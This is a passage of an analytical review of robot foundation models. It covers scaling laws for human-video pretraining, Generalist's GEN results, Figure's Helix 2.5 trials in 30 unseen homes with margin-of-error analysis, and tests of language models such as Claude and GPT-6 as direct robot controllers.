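Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, claims in a heading that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", which may be true for work with the hands. The company was then adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, more than 20 times the whole HuGE collection of humanoid recordings.

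### A scaling law for human video

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to the amount of data, computing power or parameters that went into it. For human video, several teams have found a log-linear law:

$$L = a - b\,\ln(D)$$

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from what people actually did in recordings it has not seen. D is the amount of training data in hours, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the team starts:

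$$L(D) - L(2D) = b\,\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,b$$

Zheng, Niu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then had each version predict wrist and finger movements in 2,000 new clips and took the average squared error. Their fit was

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative loss for any dataset above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. Doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 hours then cuts the loss from 0.0240 to 0.0219. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 hours cuts the loss by the same 0.0021, from 0.0171 to 0.0150, but takes ten times as much new video.

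The line accounts for 99.83% of the variation in loss between the five versions (R² = 0.9983). *Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of line for video from paired cameras, with four datasets of 2,000 to 20,000 hours, so the pattern doesn't seem to be specific to one dataset.

The line can't continue forever, because it would reach zero error at about three million hours. Generalist uses a different formula, a power law:

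$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes a fixed percentage of the loss, so the loss never reaches zero. A power law through the two ends of the EgoScale line stays within 3% of the line in between, but at a million hours it predicts about two and a half times as much loss as the line does. The measurements so far can't show which formula is right at the scale companies are now planning for.

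### Whether lower loss meant better robots

EgoScale found that training on more human video improved a robot's performance on five tasks: rolling up a shirt, taking a single card off a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The team fine-tuned each version of the model on teleoperated demonstrations of these tasks, with 100 demonstrations for most of them. The robot's average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. It gained nearly 0.1 per doubling, with no sign of levelling off.

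*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar result using success rates on a real robot, which are harder to improve than scores that give partial credit. The team varied the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours and kept the robot data, number of training steps and demonstrations the same. Success on four dexterous tasks, with 20 trials per task, rose with each increase in video.

This is good evidence that human video helps robots use their hands, but weaker evidence that loss predicts how well a robot will work. More data improved both the loss and the robot's scores, so the two would improve together across the five versions even if loss were a poor way to choose between two models trained on equal amounts of data. In OpenHLM, two policies with nearly identical error scored 31 points apart on the real robot.

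Generalist also found that prediction error wasn't enough to compare different mixtures of data. Models did better after ordinary fine-tuning when they had both low prediction error and low reverse KL divergence, which measures whether the actions a model generates resemble ones that people took. Prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording, but success at sorting cards may depend on the half second in which the fingers separate one card from the next.

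EgoScale's main results are about tabletop manipulation, because the team kept the robot's wheeled base and bending torso still. The team also tested a Unitree G1, with a separate controller for its legs, on putting a pen in a bin and dishes in a rack. Training on human video raised success on these tasks by more than 30 points.

### When robots can learn from human video

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of human video small and varied the robot data. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5, adding three to five hours of human video for each of four tasks. Each set of videos showed something that the robot recordings lacked.

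| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The gain from human video appeared only after the model had trained on a wide enough range of robot tasks, places and bodies. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that in the egg task, more robot pretraining eventually stopped helping the version without human video, while the version with it kept improving. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human hands and robot arms were separate after little pretraining but overlapped after diverse pretraining.

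This seems to conflict with EgoScale, where human video helped a model that had no earlier robot training. But EgoScale used about 1,500 times as much human video and converted people's finger movements into joint angles for the robot's hand, while Kareer and colleagues mostly left the model to learn how human movements correspond to the robot's. A huge amount of video or a careful conversion may be able to replace diverse robot data, but neither team varied both the amount of video and the conversion method.

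Shi and colleagues used human video to train a G1 robot for tasks that involve walking. They compared a policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task with one that also had 300 human demonstrations. Adding the human data raised the average score from 59% to 78% in the laboratory and from 31% to 82% in places such as homes and shops.

That gain is in percentage points. The places were new only to the robot, since people had recorded demonstrations in them. One task, carrying a pillow to a bed, had a large effect on the average. The robot-only policy scored zero on it, while the policy with human data scored 97.5%. Without that task, the gain would still be about 36 points.

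The team also tested one task, throwing away rubbish, in a place where neither people nor robots had recorded data. The score was 57.5% without human data, 75% with human data from one place and 82.5% with the same amount of data from three places. The variety of places therefore seems to matter as well as the number of hours, although each policy had only about 20 trials.

Human data was better for teaching the robot where to go than for teaching it precise work. A policy trained only on human data completed the first approach in every trial of all four tasks. But it grasped a toy from a display 5% of the time, compared with 15% for the robot-only policy and 60% for the policy trained on both. Human video and robot data seem to supply different things, so neither can fully replace the other.

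Liu and colleagues found smaller gains. They trained their HuGE models on over 2,000 hours of human and robot data and tested them on seven simulated whole-body tasks. With this pretraining, average success rose from 58% to 67% for one model design and from 60% to 65% for another, but fell slightly for a third. The researchers attribute the drop to a fault in the third model's software, which cut off part of the text describing the robot's posture.

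They also had a real G1 pick up a bottle, walk to a bin, crouch and drop the bottle in. The robot succeeded in 13 of 30 trials after training on 110 robot demonstrations, in 18 after training on 400 human demonstrations as well, and in 20 when the human arms in the videos were also replaced with robot arms. Successes rose with each change, as expected, but even the difference between 13 and 20 is small enough that chance could explain it (p ≈ 0.12).

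### Whether hand data teaches legs and torsos

Most of the hours of data in these studies contain little information about legs. About half of the data in HuGE's first training stage came from EgoDex, which shows tabletop tasks, and from clips in which the legs were not recorded, so the team added a fixed standing posture. In EgoHumanoid, the policy sends the legs only simple commands such as forward, turn and squat, so it can learn from people when to walk or squat but not how to brace a knee.

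*λ0* is the best test of this so far because it separates the two kinds of data. The model learned in three stages, first from seven public collections of hand movements, then from the 500 hours of whole-body recordings, which the team had converted into motion tokens for SONIC, and finally from robot demonstrations. The team then removed stages and did 40 runs on a real G1 across four tasks: throwing away a bottle, storing toys, carrying a box and placing a chair.

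| Human data | Successes in 40 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and whole body | 25 | 62.5% |
| Whole body only | 20 | 50.0% |
| Hands only | 9 | 22.5% |
| None | 6 | 15.0% |

Whole-body data made a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hand data may have helped too, but the difference between 25 successes and 20 is too small to be sure. The whole-body comparison slightly overstates the importance of leg movement. The part of the model that produces movements first trained in the whole-body stage, so removing that stage also gave that part less training overall.

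The same team varied the amount of whole-body data and found another log-linear law, with an R² of about 0.99. The average score, including partial credit, rose from 59.9% with no whole-body data to 64.2% with about 25 hours (5% of the data) and 80.4% with all of it, about 500 hours. Between those last two amounts, each doubling of the data added nearly four points. The team trained each version only once and says the fit doesn't justify extrapolation.

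Converting human movement for a robot takes a lot of work. When a G1 simply imitated the recorded movements through SONIC, its hands ended up 17 centimetres from where they should have been, far enough to miss most objects. Several rounds of correction reduced this to under four centimetres. Policies could then learn tasks without robot demonstrations of them, and averaged 52% on four whole-body tasks and 76% on three tasks that involved moving further.

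Human demonstrations are faster to collect than robot demonstrations, but they were no more useful per hour of labour on two tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. A human demonstration took 33 seconds of labour and a robot demonstration took 141. The score was 53% with 200 human demonstrations and 60% with 50 robot demonstrations, and each set took about two hours of labour. The main advantage of human data is that people can record it anywhere, without a robot.

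### Generalist's GEN models

Generalist has published the largest experiments by hours of data, but the company ran all the tests itself and describes them mostly in blog posts. Its model GEN-0 was trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. The company gave versions of the model different amounts of pretraining, then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16. Success on real robots also rose, in trials where the evaluators didn't know which version was running. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, also used more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

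Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026. The company reports that GEN-1, with only about an hour of robot data per task, averages a 99% success rate on simple tasks where GEN-0 reached 64%.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

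The difference between the first two columns is good evidence for pretraining. The rise in success rate from 64% to 99% is harder to attribute to data, because the data less than doubled, from 270,000 to half a million hours, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. GEN-1 also used more computing power, reinforcement learning from its own attempts, corrections from people and new techniques for running the model. These changes probably explain much of the improvement.

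The announcement doesn't give the number of trials behind each 99% figure. It shows long runs, including 200 boxes folded and 1,800 blocks packed in a row without human help. If the runs are typical, 200 successes in a row would put the failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But a company can choose which runs to show, and a run "without human help" could include times when the robot dropped something and picked it up again. Elite Robots (2026), a manufacturer of robot arms, says the box and block runs used its arms, so they aren't evidence about whole-body work.

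GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, without changes to the model's parameters. The demonstration is included in the model's input, much as a person might include an example in a question to a chatbot. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* gives an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data, though press reports of these figures differ.

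A study from the Toyota Research Institute, *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (Barreiros and colleagues, 2026), tested the value of pretraining with more statistical care. In blind, randomised trials, it compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The pretrained policies succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and learned new tasks from a fraction of the data. The gains grew with the amount and variety of pretraining. This supports Generalist's broad claim about pretraining, though again for arms rather than whole bodies.

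### Computing power

Epoch AI estimated that, in August 2025, the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1% as much computing power as the largest AI models in other fields. Its researchers collected 26 models that had controlled real robots, fitted a trend to the largest of them, and compared it with the trend for frontier models.

Training individual robot models often took less than 1% of the computation used for the largest AI models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 8.8 × 10²² for Figure's Helix, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The robot models' totals include the training of the vision and language models they were built on. The largest training effort on robotics itself took about 10²³ operations, or one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Some important models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini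 Robotics, are missing from the comparison because Epoch AI couldn't estimate their totals.

Several of the laboratories that built these robot models also train much larger models of other kinds, so they could have used more computing power if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI infers that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, limited the robot models. If so, progress could speed up once more data is available, because the computing power already exists. GEN-0 gives some support for this, since models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

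The 1% estimate is more than a year old, but the studies published in 2026 don't suggest that the gap has closed. Zheng, Niu and colleagues used 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors for their main training run. Even if the run had lasted a month, with each processor completing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would have been about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is close to the total for training GR00T N1.5 and less than 0.2% of the total for Grok 4.

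The 1% figure may soon be out of date, given what companies are spending on computing. Figure has reportedly committed $3.5 billion. At an assumed price of $5 an hour for the same kind of processor, that would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, five times Grok 4's total. A tenth of those operations, used to train a single model, would be more than 400 times GR00T N1.5's total. But the commitment may cover several years, and the money may also pay for simulation and for running the robots. It isn't evidence that anyone has yet trained a robot model on that scale.

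### From the curves to general-purpose robots

Forecasting from these curves is difficult mainly because the robots in EgoScale, GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 and λ0 received demonstrations of each test task before the test. The curves therefore show that more pretraining makes it easier to teach a robot a task by demonstration. A general-purpose robot would also have to do tasks that nobody has demonstrated, and success at those might improve at a different rate.

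A few results come closer to this. After pretraining on human video and about 50 hours of matched human and robot recordings, EgoScale's robot folded a shirt in 88% of trials and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. It learned each task or type of bottle from only one robot demonstration, plus 100 human ones. GEN-1.5 needs less demonstration data, though only for short tasks. GEN-0 was tested on a task absent from its training data, but the test measured prediction error, not whether a robot could do the task.

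The EgoScale and λ0 curves are also limited in range, since each covers only a 20-fold increase in data, or a little over four doublings. If the EgoScale score continued to rise at the same rate, it would reach its maximum after about three more doublings, at roughly 165,000 hours. That amount is attainable, since Generalist already has more data. But a perfect score would mean only that the robot could do those five tasks at a table. Researchers still wouldn't know how many hours of data it would need for a sixth task, or for one that involves stairs.

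Collecting enough whole-body data looks feasible if the λ0 curve holds. By simple extrapolation, doubling the data four more times, from 500 hours to 8,000, would raise the λ0 score to nearly 95%. Generalist was collecting more than 8,000 hours each week in late 2025, although full-body recordings need more equipment and more conversion. But the score gives partial credit, and at 80.4% the robot still failed to finish more than a third of its attempts. Figure has also reported a scaling result for Helix 2.5, alongside trials in homes that were new to its robots.

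## Trials in homes the robots had not seen

A company that sells home robots can't record demonstrations in every customer's house before the robot starts work, so the robot has to cope with rooms and objects that were missing from its training data. Physical Intelligence tested this ability with wheeled robots in 2025, and Figure did so with humanoids in 2026. In both trials, the robots had already trained on the chores, but not in the test homes.

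### π0.5 in new kitchens and bedrooms

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a trial in which two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in the sink, made beds and picked things up from bedroom floors. The company had about 400 hours of recordings from the same kind of robot in about 100 places, which did not include any of the test homes.

Given an instruction like "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes the next step in words ("pick up the pillow") and then produces one second of movement towards it. Because it handles both words and movements, it could also learn from sources other than mobile robots, including arms on fixed bases in many other homes, the older recordings used to train π0, images and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore.

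The success rate gave partial credit by averaging over the parts of a task, such as the share of objects the robot put in the right place. In a second test, the robot had to move named objects into a drawer, including kinds of object that were not in the robot data. The company repeated both tests after leaving out some of the training data.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Named objects into a drawer |
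|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without π0's recordings of other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Training on recordings from stationary robots therefore raised the score of a robot that drove around a house by 26 points on the cleaning tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that data from fixed arms helps mobile robots, though a robot on wheels does not have to learn to balance.

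Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data. Performance rose steadily with more places, and at about 100 it was close to that of a version also trained on data from the test homes. The robot still made many mistakes, both in choosing the next step and in carrying it out, but the unfamiliar surroundings were apparently no longer the main cause.

A robot that scores 83% may also fail to finish most of its chores. If it has five objects to put away and succeeds with each one 83% of the time, independently, it puts away all five in only 39% of attempts.

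### How Figure ran its trial

On 17 September 2026, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new model, Helix 2.5. The robot was the Figure 03, a humanoid that is 173 centimetres tall and weighs 61 kilograms. It attempted three chores 140 times each, or about 14 trials per home. The rules below come from Park's (2026) *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed summary of the announcement for Korean developers.

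| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Put two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |

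Figure gave no partial credit, so a trial failed if the robot folded a towel but left it outside the basket. If a person had to step in for safety, staff stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. Before each trial, they scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put down the towels without controlling how they creased, and messed up the bedding.

The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot. Figure set the test objects aside in advance, used an AI model to look for them in the training data for the three chores, and had people check the results. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in each home.

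Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores on recordings from other places, and it used those policies unchanged in all 30 homes. The robot therefore never had to work out from an instruction what making a bed involves.

All three policies started from a model trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week. According to ifeng, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. This suggests that the model learned from human activity in general, though 1.90% of Index could still include many hours of towel folding. In early September, people were uploading 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. Before filtering, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about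 960 hours, more than all of EgoDex.

### What pretraining added

Figure ran the same trial with policies that had not learned from Index. They had the same design and used the same recordings of the chores, but started from random values. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the comparison as blind.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
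| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, but Park points out that the counts in its chart come to 8.3%, a difference too small to matter.

The gain from pretraining is very large, but Figure compared its pretrained policies with policies that had no pretraining at all. Many robotics teams start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for Helix 02. In the OpenHLM experiments, starting from a vision-language model instead of random values raised average progress from 42% to 60%. Some of Figure's gain might therefore have come from any good pretraining. A third set of policies, starting from a vision-language model, would show how much Index itself contributes.

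### How small errors add up to failed chores

Tidying had the lowest success rate, probably because it has the most steps. If a chore has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance P of completing the whole chore is

$$P = p^{\,n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = P^{1/n}$$

For a room with 14 toys and a success rate of 40%, p is 0.40^(1/14), or about 0.94. The next table applies the same formula to the other chores, counting four towels and four parts of bed-making (two pillows and two sides of the duvet).

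| Chore | Steps | Success per step without Index | Success per step with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 58% | 91% |

By this estimate, the robot was better at putting away a toy than at folding a towel, even though it finished the towels more often than it tidied the whole room. To tidy the room 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.2% per toy, which means failing with about one toy in 130 instead of one in 16.

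The effect of pretraining also looks different when measured by toy rather than by room. The share of rooms that the robot tidied completely rose eightfold, from 5% to 40%, while the share of toys that it failed to put away fell by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%. Both measures are valid, because leaving one toy on the floor may be acceptable, but a bed with the duvet half on isn't much use.

Physical Intelligence's scoring is closer to the per-step figures. Under its rules, Figure's robot might have scored around 94% for tidying instead of 40%, so π0.5's 83% and Helix 2.5's 56% don't show that the older, wheeled robot was better.

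These estimates are rough because the steps aren't independent. The robot could retry a toy until its minute ran out, so the 94% already includes recoveries from missed grasps. If failures were concentrated in a few difficult homes, the true average per toy would be somewhat lower.

### How precise the 56% is

The usual 95% margin of error for 237 successes in 420 trials is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} \approx 0.047$$

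or about 5 percentage points either way. This assumes that the 420 trials were independent, but about 14 of them took place in each home. A narrow gap beside a bed makes every attempt at that bed harder, and poor light affects all the chores. Once the robot has failed several times in one home, another trial there gives less new information than a trial somewhere else.

Statisticians correct for this with the correlation ρ between trials in the same home. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With m trials per home, the margin grows by a factor of

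$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

With m = 14, the margin is about 7 points if ρ = 0.1 and between 10 and 11 points if ρ = 0.3. At the extreme, ρ = 1, the 420 trials would be only as informative as 30 independent ones, and the margin would be about 18 points. Estimating ρ requires the results for each home. A low value is plausible because the three chores used different furniture and objects.

The benefit of pretraining is clear. The difference between the two sets of policies is 48 points, and its margin of error would be about 20 points even with ρ = 1 for both sets. Tidying was clearly the hardest chore to complete, but the gap between towels and beds is within the noise, so their order is uncertain.

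Adcock also stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, ifeng reports. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a robot that completes only a fifth of its chores in a home would still succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts about 96% of the time.

None of these margins accounts for how the homes were chosen. Figure picked 30 rentals in one region. Testing more homes like these would make the 56% more precise, but it wouldn't show how the robot would do in a Tokyo flat or a farmhouse.

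### The comparison with Helix 02

Helix 02 could also control the whole body through long chores, but it learned them from data recorded in the places where it would work. Figure compared a Helix 02 policy with a Helix 2.5 policy for the same chore. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate with half as much data on the chore, in homes it had not seen, according to Wallstreetcn. Figure describes this as halving what it takes to specify a behaviour and increasing the range of deployment 30-fold, where 30 is the number of homes.

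If Helix 02 did no better in a place it knew, unfamiliar surroundings may explain only a small part of Helix 2.5's 183 failures, and the difficulty of the chores would explain the rest. Physical Intelligence's experiment with the number of training places also supports this explanation. But Figure's comparison is indirect, because the two models also had different pretraining. A better test would be to train Helix 2.5 on some recordings from the test homes and measure how much it improved. If it improved little, collecting data in more homes would probably help less than making the robot better at grasping and recovering from mistakes.

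The robot can already recover from some failures. When it missed an object or lost its hold on the duvet, it sometimes stepped back, changed its stance or walked round to the other side of the bed to try again. Figure credits Index pretraining for this ability.

### Figure's scaling law

Figure also trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before. It kept model size and the later training on chores the same, then measured how well each model predicted the robot's next action in recordings left out of its training. The error fell with each doubling.

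According to GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Figure used the first three models to predict the error of the fourth. If L(D) is the error with the smallest amount of data and L̂ is the prediction, the result was

$$\frac{|\hat{L}(8D) - L(8D)|}{L(D) - L(8D)} = 0.0054$$

The prediction was very accurate, missing by about half a percent of the total improvement. If each doubling reduced the error by about the same amount, the miss was still less than 2% of the improvement from the last doubling.

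Figure calls this the first scaling law for transfer from people to a humanoid. It is based on predictions of robot movements, while EgoScale's main curve is based on predictions of human movements. But the λ0 team found a similar line for a humanoid's actual task scores. Figure's trials in homes compared policies with and without Index pretraining, so they don't show how the 56% would change with twice as much data.

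The planned expansion is also far outside the measured range. According to ifeng, Figure intends to increase Index collection a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings, while the experiment covered three. Some of the computing power Figure has ordered will not arrive until the second half of 2027, so the largest test of the law is probably at least a year away.

### Speed and supervision

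The best available evidence on speed is a reporter's timing of Figure's videos. Zhidongxi found that after a person handed the robot a basket, it took about a minute and a half to tidy a room, including a second try at the last item. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, an average of more than 75 seconds each. These are single runs that Figure chose to show, and the time limit for the towels was 12 minutes.

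Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, which is a lot for a robot demonstration. But if the 420 trials averaged even 90 seconds each, they would total more than ten hours, and the video would show less than half of that.

A slow robot is still useful if its owners can leave it to work alone, but the 56% success rate doesn't show whether they could leave this one. A toy left under the sofa and a moment when staff had to step in both count as failures, though only the second would put a child or a pet at risk. A breakdown of the 183 failures by cause would help a buyer more than a success rate a few percentage points higher.

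### What the critics said

Tony Zhao, who led the work on ALOHA and now runs the home robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's own model folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). As GeekPark notes, the two results can't be compared directly, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's model would fold four in a row 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%. But Sunday's result is little evidence of how well the robot handles unfamiliar homes and objects unless the ones in its trials were also new to it. Zhao also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

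Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but went further, arguing that they prove imitation learning can't generalise, since a robot that generalises would work in a new place every time. This seems too strong, because his definition doesn't distinguish a robot that is unreliable even in the room where it trained from one that fails because its surroundings are new. The jump from 8% to 56% shows that the robot learned something from the videos of people that helped it work in new homes.

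GeekPark's reporter thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. ifeng points out that rentals may lack everyday mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the sofa. Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, judges 56% too low for everyday chores.

A trial of three chores also can't show how well the robot would do a fourth. For a new chore, such as cooking or cleaning a mirror, Figure would have to record demonstrations and fine-tune another policy. Chores that involve heat, water or glass might need far more data than handling towels. ifeng suggests that 10 to 12 chores at 80% to 90% would make limited home trials more attractive. According to GeekPark, OpenAI's GPT-6 has raised some roboticists' expectations because it can attempt tasks it wasn't specifically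 trained for and correct itself when an attempt fails.

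## Tests of general-purpose language models as robot controllers

Figure had to record demonstrations and train a separate policy for each of its three chores. A general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, can attempt a chore with only an instruction and a camera image. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In SayCan, a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be harder than planning the steps. For the next four years, researchers mostly used language models for planning and specialised policies for movement.

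### Anthropic's July 2026 study

Berman and colleagues tested how much of a robot's movement a language model could handle itself. They ran twelve models from five companies on three toy control problems and three simulated robots: the four-legged, 12-joint Unitree Go2, the G1 humanoid, and a Franka arm in a kitchen. They also tried some of the models on a real Go2. The models had no robot-specific preparation, and the researchers gave them several kinds of access.

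| Method | What the language model supplies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control of legs | Commands for the motors at every step | No model stood the G1 up from the floor |
| Direct control of the arm | A small movement of the gripper at every step | 0 to 5.5% success on 40 kitchen tasks |
| Writing a controller | A Python program that runs the robot | The best programs balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
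| Training a controller | The reward, network and training schedule | Some could train the Go2 to stand, none the G1 |
| Steering a pretrained gait | Walking speed and direction | At best 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |
| Supervising a VLA | A decision to accept, change or replace each movement | Much better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |

The composite score, which averages results across every robot body and task except navigation with the pretrained gait, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is not a success rate, and Mythos Preview, which had the best result at moving the arm directly, still failed at about 19 of every 20 kitchen tasks. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and touch the right object.

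Once a pretrained gait handled the walking, the models failed mainly because they lost track of where the robot was. On the real Go2, none of them could complete a loop of an office corridor. Some missed an opening as the robot passed it, and others treated the corner as already turned. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

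A simple tool for locating objects raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool was a red cross on the gripper camera's image that the model could move to check what was at a given point and how far away it was. Depth maps and object outlines contain much of the same information, but they made little difference.

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much better a model can do with exact information. An unmodified Claude agent that could read the simulator's state, which a real robot can't do, succeeded in 84.9% of trials on LIBERO, the benchmark from which Berman and colleagues adapted their kitchens. The two studies ran their trials differently, so the gap between their success rates can't all be due to vision. But the gap fits the result with the red cross and suggests that the models could choose roughly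 the right action for an object before they could locate it precisely.

Language models that write robot programs do poorly if people haven't prepared useful functions for them, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. But CaP-Agent0, an agent with better support for planning and checking its work, used only basic functions and still matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks.

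### Why supervision made a good VLA worse

In the supervision test, the VLA, MolmoAct from the Allen Institute for AI, proposed each arm movement, and the language model could pass the proposal on unchanged, edit it or replace it. Every language model did worse on the 40 familiar tasks than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

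Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose the VLA succeeds in a share v of attempts. The language model takes over in a share q of them, without any ability to tell which ones are going wrong, and then succeeds in a share m. The combined success rate is

$$S = (1-q)\,v + q\,m$$

If v is 90%, m is 5% and the model takes over a fifth of the time, S drops to 73%. This is only a rough approximation, because the models intervened in single movements rather than whole attempts. But it shows that a supervisor with poor motor skills should take over from the VLA only if it is good at recognising failure.

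When v is zero, by contrast, a language model has nothing to lose by intervening. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed. Opus 4 and 4.1 kept following the VLA about as often as before, which suggests that they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it much less and completed a few attempts, as did Google's Gemini 3.1. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Each model had 36 trials, so the ranking is uncertain, but the best supervisors almost certainly helped, because the VLA never succeeded on its own.

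### The speed gap

Balance requires 83 commands a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4. They would have to become 200 to 400 times faster, which is about eight or nine doublings. That estimate is for models that answer without reasoning first. At high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

The physics of falling makes that delay impossible to work around. For a robot that leans slightly and makes no correction, the lean θ grows as

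$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where h is the height of its weight above the ankles and g is the acceleration of gravity. With h at 70 centimetres, τ is about 0.27 seconds. At 83 commands a second, the lean grows by only 0.1% between commands, which is easy to correct. At one command every two and a half seconds, it grows almost 6,000-fold. To stay within ten degrees for that long, the robot would have to start within two thousandths of a degree of perfect balance.

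Berman and colleagues paused the simulator for the legs, so those results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. Even then, none could get the humanoid up. They didn't pause it for the arm, so the arm results are closer to what a real robot would do.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. In a trial described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was used to control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, but failed after five seconds because it couldn't produce commands quickly enough. In practice, a whole-body controller like SONIC has to handle balance, so the language model only needs to be fast enough for the task. Several seconds per decision may be fine for clearing a table, but that is too slow to catch a slipping plate.

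### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable on real arms

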